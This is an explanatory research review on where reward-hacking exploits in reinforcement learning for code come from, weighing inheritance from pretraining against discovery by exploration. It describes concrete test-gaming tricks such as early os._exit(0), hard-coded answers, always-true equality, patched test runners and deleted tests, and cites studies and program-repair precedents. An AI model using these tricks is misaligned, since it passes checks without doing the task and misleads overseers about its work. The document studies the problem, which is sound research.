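# Where the first exploits in code reinforcement learning come from: pretraining or exploration

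## How reinforcement learning for code can pay for an exploit

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score in training without doing what the score's designers wanted. When language models learn to write programs, the score usually comes from running their code against tests, and training makes the kind of response that passed more likely. Some models begin to pass the tests without solving the problem, for example by stopping the test run early or copying the expected answers into the program. Such a response is an exploit, or reward hack, and the flaw in the tests or their surroundings that allows it is a loophole. Researchers disagree about where the first exploit comes from when nobody set out to teach the model one.

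In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, including a lot of public code. Many developers then add supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given responses. This is called distillation if another, usually stronger, model wrote those responses. Reinforcement learning (RL) typically follows. In RL, the model produces its own attempts instead of imitating given responses, and a program called the verifier determines which attempts receive a reward.

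### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI, gives the settings of one such run. At each step the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, producing 512 sampled attempts, called rollouts. The 16 rollouts for one question form a group. Over 10,400 steps, the total came to more than five million rollouts. For programming problems, the verifier ran each response against a fixed suite of test cases.

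Many recipes reduce the test results to a binary reward. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training coding agents, the environment loads the tests after the agent finishes, runs them on the state the agent left behind, and returns 1.0 if all pass and 0.0 otherwise. No second model reads the code, and intermediate steps receive no reward. *X-Coder* (2026), a recipe for competition programming, instead gives partial credit equal to the fraction of tests passed.

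The training program then compares each rollout with the rest of its group. The usual method, group relative policy optimisation, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The update makes tokens more likely if their rollout had a positive advantage and less likely if it had a negative one. A cap limits how far one update can move any probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

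With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula gives each passing rollout an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failing one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of the group that passes. When 8 of 16 rollouts pass, the advantages are +1 and −1. When only one passes, it gets +3.87 and the fifteen failures get −0.26 each. If all sixteen pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A lone success is therefore reinforced most strongly, and on a hard problem it may well be an exploit.

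### Four programs with the same reward

Take a prompt that asks for a function returning the second-largest distinct number in a list, and suppose the prompt shows the three tests:

```python
assert second_largest([1, 2, 3]) == 2
assert second_largest([4, 9, 7]) == 7
assert second_largest([10, 5]) == 5
```

Four of the rollouts might look like this:

```python
# Correct solution
def second_largest(nums):
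    return sorted(set(nums))[-2]

# Honest mistake: forgets that numbers can repeat
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(nums)[-2]

# Lookup table
def second_largest(nums):
    return {(1,2,3): 2, (4,9,7): 7, (10,5): 5}[tuple(nums)]

# Early exit
import os
def second_largest(nums):
    os._exit(0)
```

The honest mistake returns 6 for the list [6, 6, 2], where the right answer is 2, but the tests miss the error because none of them contains a repeated number. The lookup table fails on every list outside the tests. The early exit computes nothing. It ends the process before the first test comparison runs and returns status code 0, which by convention means success. A verifier that checks only the status code therefore records a pass.

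If the other four rollouts in a group of eight fail, each of these programs gets an advantage of exactly +1. The correct one gets no bonus, because the reward depends only on the outcome of the test run. Training reinforces an exploit "just as it would reinforce a real solution" (Gui, 2026, *Coding or Cheating*).

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate rewards to define the gap between passing a test and solving the task. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can rewrite both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns True. The true reward is 1 if the expression equals the original target and uses each number once. A hack is any rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Training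 uses only the proxy reward and a small reward for formatting. The artificial puzzle is useful because its true reward takes very little compute to calculate, whereas an ordinary software task has no such second reward and the trainer has only the tests.

The early-exit loophole comes from how common test tools work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained models against pytest, the standard test runner for Python. Pytest executes the model's code and also loads files the model has written, so a submission can reach the code that grades it. To audit passes, they built a stricter evaluator that calls the function in an isolated process and compares the returned values as text. They confirm a hack only if a detector finds a known trick in the code, the ordinary evaluator passes the submission and the strict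 one fails it. Each check alone can mislead, because the trick may sit in code that never runs and the strict evaluator may fail a submission for an unrelated reason.

For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models, in which a second network scores the response, because models tend to learn to hack them during large-scale training. Rule-based checks remove that weakness, but they are only as good as the tests and the process that runs them.

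### Passive false positives and active tampering

A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts. The honest mistake is a passive false positive, in which the program attempts the task and the tests are too limited to catch its error. The early exit is also a false positive, but it is active tampering because it interferes with the process that produces the verdict. A lookup table falls somewhere between the two, since it leaves the test machinery alone but is useful only for passing the tests.

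Weak tests accept wrong programs often enough to distort the reward, even when the model does not tamper with them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares two training runs of the same small model on the same beginner-level Python tasks, one with the original tests and one with a much larger set. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, with no matching gain on held-out tasks. A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time it appears, so these errors do not average out as random noise would. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), experiments that included problems with weak or faulty tests converged early on poor policies or even collapsed.

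Real data contains a mix of passive and active cases. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked 873 recorded solutions that had passed their tests, all from a set used to train an open coding agent. A review by language models classified 6.9% as wrong fixes (other model reviewers gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no human labelled any). One of these patches checked for the random seeds that the test used and returned answers from a prepared table. Another loaded only 400 of the 589 required components, which looks like ordinary incomplete work.

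Honest but buggy code can be mistaken for hacking, which complicates any measured rate of hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* compared an exploitable verifier with a secure one during training and found that such code accounted for many of the apparent hacks. To avoid this error, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) counts a response as a hack in one of its environments only if it passes every example in the prompt and none of the remaining tests. That rule misses some real hacks, such as a lookup table with a half-working fallback that passes a few of the remaining tests. Which response counts as the first exploit in a run therefore depends on how the experimenters define a hack.

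### The exploits that recur

A handful of tricks turn up again and again:

- Hard-coding expected outputs. The program recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers, or returns one constant that happens to fit.
- Exiting before the assertions. The program ends the test process with a success code, so that no failure goes on record.
- Redefining equality. The function returns an object whose comparison with anything at all comes out true, and the check "result equals 7" then succeeds whatever the result is.
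- Redefining or patching the test function. In another of Deng and colleagues' environments the prompt mentions a function called `run_tests()` without showing it, and the model can write its own, weaker version. With pytest, a configuration file can change the reporting so that failed tests appear as passed.
- Skipping or deleting tests. A test that never runs cannot fail.
- Changing the problem. In the arithmetic puzzle, a model can replace the target with a number it is able to reach.

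Several of these have innocent counterparts in human code, where programmers also skip broken tests and stub out unfinished functions.

A model can hard-code answers without knowing about test tools, as long as it can see or remember the examples. Manual inspection of 700 rollouts from a model trained with the X-Coder recipe found 60 with a hacking pattern, and 56 of those contained hard-coded sample inputs and outputs. Of the 60, 59 failed all the benchmark's hidden tests. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of exploits in command-line tasks, has a different mix. Its largest category, programs that pass the tests but implement no real logic, has 2,243 entries, and fabricated outputs account for 1,071. The models that produced these exploits had instructions to look for ways around the verifier, so the counts show what the tasks permit but are poor evidence of which exploits a model first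 finds by chance in training.

### Policy, prior and temperature

The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The prior is that distribution before RL begins, and the base rate is the share of the prior's responses that are exploits. Experimenters estimate the base rate by sampling. Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 responses per prompt in one environment and 256 in the other, so their estimate could easily be zero for an exploit much rarer than one in 1,024 or one in 256, respectively.

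The model writes one token at a time. At each position it assigns a score $\ell_v$ to every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(\ell_v / \tau)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(\ell_{v'} / \tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature. Values above 1 flatten the distribution and make rare tokens more likely, while values below 1 sharpen it. Suppose that at one point in a program, the token that begins an early exit has a probability of 1% at temperature 1, and one ordinary continuation has the other 99%. The exit token's probability rises to about 2.1% at temperature 1.2 and falls to about 0.14% at 0.7. Temperature plays no comparable part in supervised training. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Look Inward to Explore Outward* that in RL the model learns from the responses it samples, so temperature shapes what it can learn.

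Entropy measures how spread out the choices are. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) gives the standard formula for a single position, where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$ at the chosen temperature:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if all tokens are equally likely. In the example above, it is 0.056 at temperature 1, about 0.10 at 1.2 and about 0.01 at 0.7. An even split between the two tokens would give 0.69.

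Sampling settings vary between training runs. The DeepSeek-R1 run used a temperature of 1 and lowered it to 0.7 in a later stage, where higher values produced incoherent text. Deng and colleagues used 0.7 and, at each position, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. The early exit in the example could not occur under that rule.

### Discovery, onset and what is in dispute

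Discovery is the first time in training that the model samples a given exploit and is rewarded for it. Onset comes later, and Deng and colleagues define it as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are exploits. Onset is easy to see in an averaged curve, but discovery can be a single rollout among 512, too few to show up in the average.

Between an exploit's first appearance and its onset, its frequency typically stays low for a while and then climbs quickly. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the company Prime Intellect trained a small model to write prose, with a hidden reward for using the word "silver". The word stayed near zero at first, climbed to about half of the responses over roughly 20 steps, and then dominated the responses. For this growth to start, the model had to have some chance of producing the word, and the responses in a batch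 had to differ in whether they contained it. A keyword is much simpler than a program that subverts its tests, but both conditions follow from the advantage formula and should hold for code as well. Most experiments report onset, so a model that reaches it early may have found the exploit sooner or may only have amplified it faster.

Pretraining and exploration overlap as explanations for the first exploits, because every rollout is sampled from the current policy, which starts as the prior and is then changed by training. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that softmax gives some probability to every finite response the sampling rules allow, though many are too improbable to appear in any realistic number of samples. The dispute is over what in the prior the exploit came from and how much chance contributed.

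The model may have learned the early exit in pretraining, by reading that a process ending with status 0 counts as a success. It may have copied the trick from another model's solutions during fine-tuning. Or it may have known only that programs sometimes call an exit function, and put such a call in the wrong place once, on a problem where everything else failed. If the exploit came from specific knowledge, a model that never saw the relevant documents or solutions should find it late or not at all. If it came mostly from luck, repeated runs from the same starting model should differ widely in when it first appears.

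## The view that exploits are inherited from the pretrained model

On this view, the starting model already produces an occasional exploit before reinforcement learning (RL) begins. The verifier rewards exploits along with correct solutions, so training makes both more common. The first exploit in a run is the first one the model happened to sample, and it comes from what the model learned before RL.

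The mathematics behind this view predates the current coding runs. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treated the starting model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) brought the same interpretation into writing on AI alignment. Under this interpretation, if an early exit and a correct program both pass the tests, passing is not evidence for one over the other, so the odds between them should stay where earlier training left them.

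### The filter result

Take a single prompt. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives response $y$, and $r(y)$ the reward for it. Training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the policy has not changed and grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The number $\beta$ sets how much the divergence counts against the reward.

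The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for the logarithm leaves $r(y)/\beta$ minus a constant that is the same for every response. Exponentiating and renormalising then gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

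The objective is strictly concave, so no other policy does as well. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If $a$ and $b$ earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the odds between them do not change. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes RL at this optimum as a filter that changes the total probability of the accepted responses but not their relative probabilities.

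Suppose the starting model solves a task honestly in 30% of its attempts, exploits the tests in 0.3% and fails in the rest. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the formula gives:

| | Honest | Exploit | Failing | Exploits among rewarded responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 0.3% | 69.7% | 0.99% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 53.6% | 0.54% | 45.8% | 0.99% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 75.5% | 0.76% | 23.7% | 0.99% |
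| $\beta = 0.1$ | 99.0% | 0.99% | 0.01% | 0.99% |

Both the exploit and the honest solution become at most 3.3 times as common. About one rewarded response in a hundred is an exploit, whatever the value of $\beta$. Li and colleagues confirmed this prediction in a toy task, single-digit multiplication with 100 possible answers, where they could compute every probability exactly. The share of accepted answers that were wrong stayed the same, to within rounding error, for every $\beta$ from 0.05 to 2.

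The argument fails if there is no penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that at $\beta = 0$ every policy that always passes has the same score, whether its passes are all honest or all exploits. Even a tiny penalty breaks the tie in favour of the starting model's mix of honest passes and exploits. In the example, a policy that always passes and keeps that mix has a divergence of $-\log 0.303 = 1.19$ from the starting model, while one that always exploits has at least $-\log 0.003 = 5.81$. Some recent recipes drop the penalty, so for them the filter is a hypothesis about how training behaves, not a theorem about its optimum. Dropping it may matter less than the algebra implies, since *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training at the same distance from the starting model.

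### Tasks that only an exploit can pass

The filter preserves odds only between responses with equal rewards, so exploits can take over on hard tasks. If the model in the example never solves the task honestly but still exploits the tests in 0.3% of attempts, exploits are the only rewarded responses both before and after training. At $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy then exploits in 98.5% of attempts, compared with 0.99% in the original example.

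Partial credit has a similar effect. If a legitimate but incomplete program passes 60% of the tests and earns 0.6, while an exploit that exits early earns 1, the formula multiplies the exploit's odds relative to that program by $e^{0.4/\beta}$, or about 55 at $\beta = 0.1$.

The average exploit share over many tasks can therefore rise, as if training amplified exploits, even if training is a perfect filter. In the two example tasks combined, exploits make up 2% of all rewarded responses before training, because nearly all the rewards come from the solvable task. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the model comes to pass both tasks every time and the pooled share rises to about 50%, although the mix of rewarded responses within each task does not change. Li and colleagues prove the general result and recommend comparing shares task by task. A rising exploit rate across a whole run is weak evidence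 against inheritance unless the experimenters show that it rose on tasks the model could solve honestly.

### The MBPP experiment

The most direct test of inheritance in code is *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the experiment with inflated rewards described earlier. Its tasks come from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a public set of short exercises with about three tests each. An extension, MBPP+, has about 105 tests for each of the same tasks. The experiment's two arms shared the same 250 training tasks, random seeds, settings and amount of computation, and differed only in which tests determined the reward. The leaky arm used the original tests, and the hardened arm used only the extra ones. A rewarded false positive is a rollout in the leaky arm that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones.

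Each arm had five runs of 400 steps, with eight rollouts per group, a temperature of 1 and no KL penalty. The filter theorem does not cover such runs, so the experiment checks whether training still acts like a filter in these runs.

Before training, the experimenter drew 16 solutions per task from the starting model and calculated what fraction of those that passed the original tests were false positives, meaning they failed the extra tests. If exploits are inherited, this leakiness score should predict which tasks later reward wrong programs. It did, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between the score and the share of false positives among a task's rewarded rollouts, and 0.79 after controlling for the task's difficulty. The overall false-positive rate was also similar, at 15.3% of passing samples before training, 14.5% in the first quarter of the run and 15.2% in the last quarter, with no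 significant trend during training.

The experiment's main criteria were preregistered. The first, on damage to ability, required the leaky arm to end less than 1.5 percentage points behind the hardened arm on 292 held-out tasks scored with the extra tests. The leaky arm ended 0.20 points behind, with an upper bound of 0.75. The criterion also required that the share of false positives not trend upward, and it did not.

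The design was then repeated on two other model families under a second preregistration, with DeepSeek-Coder as the decisive one. DeepSeek-Coder met all three of its criteria: at least 10% of the false positives were genuinely wrong programs, the audit score predicted where the false positives occurred, and they were concentrated on the tasks the audit had flagged.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
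|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between audit score and false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| False-positive share on flagged tasks minus share on clean ones | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives that were genuinely wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Trend in false-positive share over 400 steps | flat | falling | flat |

The third row is needed because some of the extra tests are wrong. For example, one task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters, but a bug in the reference solution makes the expected output for "Aaa" 0 instead of 1. The experimenter therefore classified all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the Qwen runs under written rules. Successive versions of the rules excused more programs, which lowered the share classified as genuinely wrong from 68.8% to 47.6%. Roughly half of the misdirected reward in these runs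 therefore went to programs with real bugs.

Training could have amplified the bugs. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing rollout, every pass was a false positive, so wrong programs received all the positive advantage. Yet their share did not grow. A preregistered test doubled the run to 800 steps in the DeepSeek and Llama families, with three seeds per arm, and again found no growth. That result is solid for DeepSeek-Coder, where the test could detect a rise of about 0.4 points per 100 steps, but less certain for Llama, where it would have missed a total rise of four points nearly two-thirds of the time.

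The most direct examination of where the exploits came from was an exploratory analysis. The experimenter picked 11 tasks on which false positives persisted through training, each with a characteristic wrong output. The experimenter then sampled new solutions from the models as they were before RL. On 9 of the 11 tasks, the characteristic output made up at least as large a share of false positives before training as after it. Other ways of averaging gave 7 and 10 tasks. In the largest exception, the share rose from 50% to 94.5%, but the extra tests for that task wrongly enforced a rule that the task description never mentions.

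These results fit inheritance well, though some would also fit other accounts. A task with weak tests will let wrong programs through whatever their source, so the correlation with the audit partly reflects the tests and not the model's habits. The comparison of wrong outputs is better evidence because it is based on the particular mistake. The flat trend is less surprising than it seems, since training changed these models only a little, raising held-out pass rates on MBPP by 2.3 to 2.9 points. Models this small may also be poor at finding new ways to pass the tests.

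Supporters can also cite a study of noisy rewards, though it is only weakly relevant to exploits. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP while reversing every verdict in randomly chosen groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average validation score stayed within one point of clean training, although larger losses were within the uncertainty (2.9 points at the 20% rate and 4.3 at the 5% rate). A reversal flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so at a 20% rate the expected signal keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its size. However, the errors were redrawn each time a task came up, so they did not persist as a real loophole would.

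### Does RL sharpen a model or extend it?

The inheritance view of exploits is a special case of a wider claim, that RL makes a language model better at finding answers it could already reach but does not give it new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this claim in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts passes. If RL taught new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead of the base model even when both get hundreds of attempts.

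The trained model did not stay ahead as the number of attempts grew. On a set of competition mathematics problems used for training, 450 steps of RL raised pass@1 from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. The results on code were similar. Yue and colleagues report that, in repeated attempts at about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The starting model had also solved all but one of those 20.

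The starting model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though this analysis covered only two problems. In contrast, a model distilled from a stronger model's reasoning outperformed its own starting model at every $k$. If exploits follow the same pattern, RL alone should rarely produce one that is absent from the starting model's samples, while fine-tuning on another model's solutions could introduce it.

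The wider claim remains in dispute. Dymetman counts it among a growing number of findings that RL improves single attempts but narrows the range of answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that a curriculum, a deliberate ordering of the training material, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters and gave each answer in a single response, so they could not act, see the outcome and try again. Coding agents now can, and an agent that can read error messages and inspect its test files has more ways to come across a loophole.

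Even if the claim holds for reasoning, it transfers imperfectly to exploits. Yue and colleagues explain the limit by the size of the search space: a response far from the model's usual outputs is nearly always nonsense and earns no reward. This is plausible for a new proof, which needs many correct steps in a row. But an early exit needs only one line in the right place, and a stray line that ends the process with a success code does earn a reward. However, an exploit that short is also likely to appear occasionally in the starting model's own samples. Researchers can check this with pass@k by running the starting model many times against the exploitable tests and looking for the tampering among the attempts that pass.

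### From wrong programs to tampering

The MBPP experiment did not make that check for tampering because it had no cases to study. A scan of the false positives in all three families found no signs of hacking. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and on the task with the most persistent bug, all 55 genuinely wrong records were different programs. Such mistakes are common before training, at about 15% of passing samples, so the model samples them from the first step. There is no need to explain how it found them, as there would be for an exploit that appears once in a million attempts.

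Calling a very rare exploit "inherited" requires a minimum rate at which the starting model must produce it. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so the starting model could in principle produce any exploit that training might find. Without a minimum rate, no experiment could count against the view. A testable version would hold that the exploits seen in training also appear in a realistic number of samples from the starting model, and that their rates in those samples predict which appear first in training.

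A starting model's exploits could also come from instruction tuning, in which a model learns to follow requests from example responses, rather than from pretraining. All three models in the MBPP experiment had already gone through this stage, as had the models in Yue and colleagues' coding tests. The leakiness scores of individual tasks correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 between the model families, which points to a shared source. Overlapping pretraining data would explain this, but so would task wording that tends to lead any programmer to the same mistake.

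The last difficulty is that the inheritance view can be right about where an exploit came from and still not explain how it spread. For exploits to go from 1% to 90% of the rewarded responses on a task the model can also solve honestly, their odds against honest solutions must rise by a factor of 891. A pure filter leaves those odds unchanged. In *Countdown-Code*, the arithmetic puzzle with an editable test file, RL did amplify hacks after fine-tuning had planted a small number of them. Real training can behave differently from a filter because, as Li and colleagues show, an update on one prompt changes weights that every other prompt also uses.

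## The view that exploits are found by trial and error

Search programs that had never read human text exploited flawed scoring rules long before anyone trained a language model to write code. Their record supports the view that exploits are found by trial and error rather than inherited from pretraining. On this view, training produces variations, the reward favours those that score well, and the first exploit is a variation that arose by chance. The system doesn't need an earlier tendency to cheat, as long as its search can reach a flaw in the scoring rule.

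### Systems that learned only from a score

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an RL agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers assumed that the game's score would reflect progress in the race, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for advancing around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

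An exploit like this can grow in small steps, because the boat earns points for each target as soon as it hits it. A boat that turns back for one extra target already scores a little more than one that sails on. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations as one possible remedy, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the race. Human examples would steer the agent away from the exploit, whereas in the inheritance view they lead it toward exploits.

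In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks on Atari games with an evolution strategy, which changes a network's weights at random and moves towards the changes that score well. Each network had about 1.7 million weights and started from random values. At every iteration, the algorithm made 798 altered copies, played one game with each, and combined the changes from the best 50.

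In the game Q*bert, where the player hops between platforms, this method produced two exploits. In one, the agent jumped off the edge when an enemy was next to it, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy earned a new one, so it could repeat this indefinitely. In the other, the agent completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The researchers did not know why the game behaved this way.

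Luck mattered a great deal in the three Q*bert runs. Their final networks averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points over 30 games each, and only the first average was high enough to reflect the bug. Even the network that could trigger the bug scored low in 22 of its 30 games, although the games differed only in their starting conditions. However, each run began from its own random weights, so the differences between runs reflect luck in those weights as well as luck during training.

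*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who work with simulated evolution, in which a program copies candidate solutions with random changes and gives the highest scorers the most offspring. When Karl Sims scored virtual creatures on their average speed over the ground, they evolved to be tall and rigid and just fell over. In a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one evolved player won many games by choosing squares extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

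The quickest discovery came in a 1997 simulation of brakes for aircraft landing on a carrier. Robert Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but near-perfect scores appeared almost at once because an exploit was much easier to reach than a working brake. An enormous braking force overflowed the calculation, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero.

These anecdotes show that random variation can find exploits, including one that crashes the opponent's software. But the editors chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising, so they don't indicate how often random variation finds exploits.

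### Program repair by random edits

Automated program repair is the closest precedent for RL on code, because the search edits real programs and selects the edits by their results on a test suite. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues tested the repair system GenProg on 105 defects in eight open-source C programs. They reported repairing 55, at an average cost of $7.32 per successful run.

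GenProg starts with a faulty program, the tests it already passes and at least one test it fails. It then searches as follows:

1. It picks a statement to change, strongly favouring statements that run only in the failing tests.
2. With equal probability, it deletes the statement, inserts another one before it, or replaces it. Any new code comes from elsewhere in the same program.
3. It scores each patch on the failing tests and a random sample of the others, with the failing tests counting double.
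4. It combines and mutates the patches that score best, and stops when one passes every test.

GenProg gamed its tests even though nothing in this procedure encodes a human habit of doing so. Lehman and colleagues describe a faulty sorting program whose tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One candidate deleted those files, and the test function then gave every candidate a perfect score. When experimenters limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses no processor time.

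In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) rechecked the published patches by comparing the programs' outputs with the right answers. They also examined two related systems: RSRepair, which replaces the evolutionary search with a purely random one, and AE, which tries to skip patches equivalent to ones it has already tested.

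| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Gave the right output on every test | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Gave the right output on every test, but equivalent to a single deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches covered only 2 of the 105 defects. A "single deletion" in the last row means removing one statement or block, or inserting one return or exit statement that skips the code after it. Typically, only one test used the faulty feature, and removing the feature made that test pass. For one defect in libtiff, an image library, the patches removed a faulty overflow check and reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run code.

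The other 304 GenProg patches failed at least one test when Qi and colleagues checked the outputs, and all of them were for two programs. In libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, and 137 bad patches passed. The remaining 167 were patches to the interpreter for the PHP language. The script that ran PHP's tests was also written in PHP and ran on the patched interpreter, so a patch could make the script exit with code 0 even though a test had failed. The harness also counted some crashes as passes. GenProg's random edits exploited the same loophole as the early exit in language models, without any information about what an exit code means.

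Qi and colleagues then repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and repeated the runs. GenProg produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. One explanation is that the edits GenProg could make included few correct patches. Another is that the score could not guide the search toward one. Most of the programs failed only one test at the start, so a patch either passed that test or showed no progress, and without signs of partial progress an evolutionary search does little better than random guessing. RL with an all-or-nothing reward has the same limitation on a problem that the model has never passed.

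Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to find out how much GenProg's evolutionary search contributed. Kali found patches that passed every test for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg. It found correct patches for three defects, and GenProg found them for two. Removing functionality is therefore sometimes the right repair, but mostly it was the easiest way to pass the tests.

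The proportions of good and bad patches explain much of this record. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, examined the candidate patches available to two later systems, SPR and Prophet. Most defects had at most one correct patch, and often none. Wrong patches that passed all the tests were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones. For PHP they were only tens of times as common, which Long and Rinard attribute to its having at least ten times as many tests as the other programs. A search with no preference among passing patches will usually find a wrong one first.

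Prophet ranks candidate patches by features learned from successful human patches. For 15 of the 19 defects with a correct patch in its basic search space, the first patch to pass the tests was correct. This knowledge of human code made false positives less likely, and OpenAI had expected human demonstrations to have a similar effect in the boat race.

GenProg is strong evidence that test gaming can arise without examples of gaming to imitate. But people had written every statement it inserted, and its designers had decided that a third of its edits would be deletions. Any search makes some changes more often than others, and GenProg's frequent deletions made functionality easy to remove.

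### From random edits to sampled programs

Classical agents explore by trying different joystick movements, weights or program statements, so they can find an exploit only through a few small changes or a lucky large one. In RL on language models, exploration comes mainly from random choices among tokens, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). But the model chooses each token based on everything before it, so the result is usually a complete and meaningful program. Two rollouts may therefore differ in their approach, not just by random edits. For example, one may sort a list while another scans it twice.

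Random changes to code usually break it. *Satori-SWE* (2025), which applies evolutionary search to software repair, uses a language model to produce the variations because random ones often introduce syntax errors or undefined variables.

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, directly compared random edits with those of a language model. They took a short function that reports whether the sum of four bits is odd or even, and introduced up to five bugs. Four of the bugs misnamed a variable and the fifth changed the divisor from two to three. To succeed, a single attempt had to turn the faulty function into one that passed its tests. The success rate of random edits fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts succeeded with all five. A language model with 300 million parameters, trained on human code changes, could fix all five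 at once. Its success rate dropped noticeably only with the fifth bug, which was of a different kind.

The comparison favoured the model in one respect, because it could read the function's description and a message announcing a bug fix, while the random editor could not. The task was also to fix a bug rather than to find an exploit. Still, an exploit that needs several coordinated changes is hard to reach through random edits for the same reason, and a language model can make those changes together.

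Even a single line illustrates the gap. Suppose a program already imports the `os` module and needs only the line `os._exit(0)` to end the test process with a success code. The line has 11 characters. A random typist with the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard would produce it with probability

$$95^{-11} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-22}$$

or about once in 5.7 sextillion attempts. At a million attempts per second, the average wait would be 180 million years.

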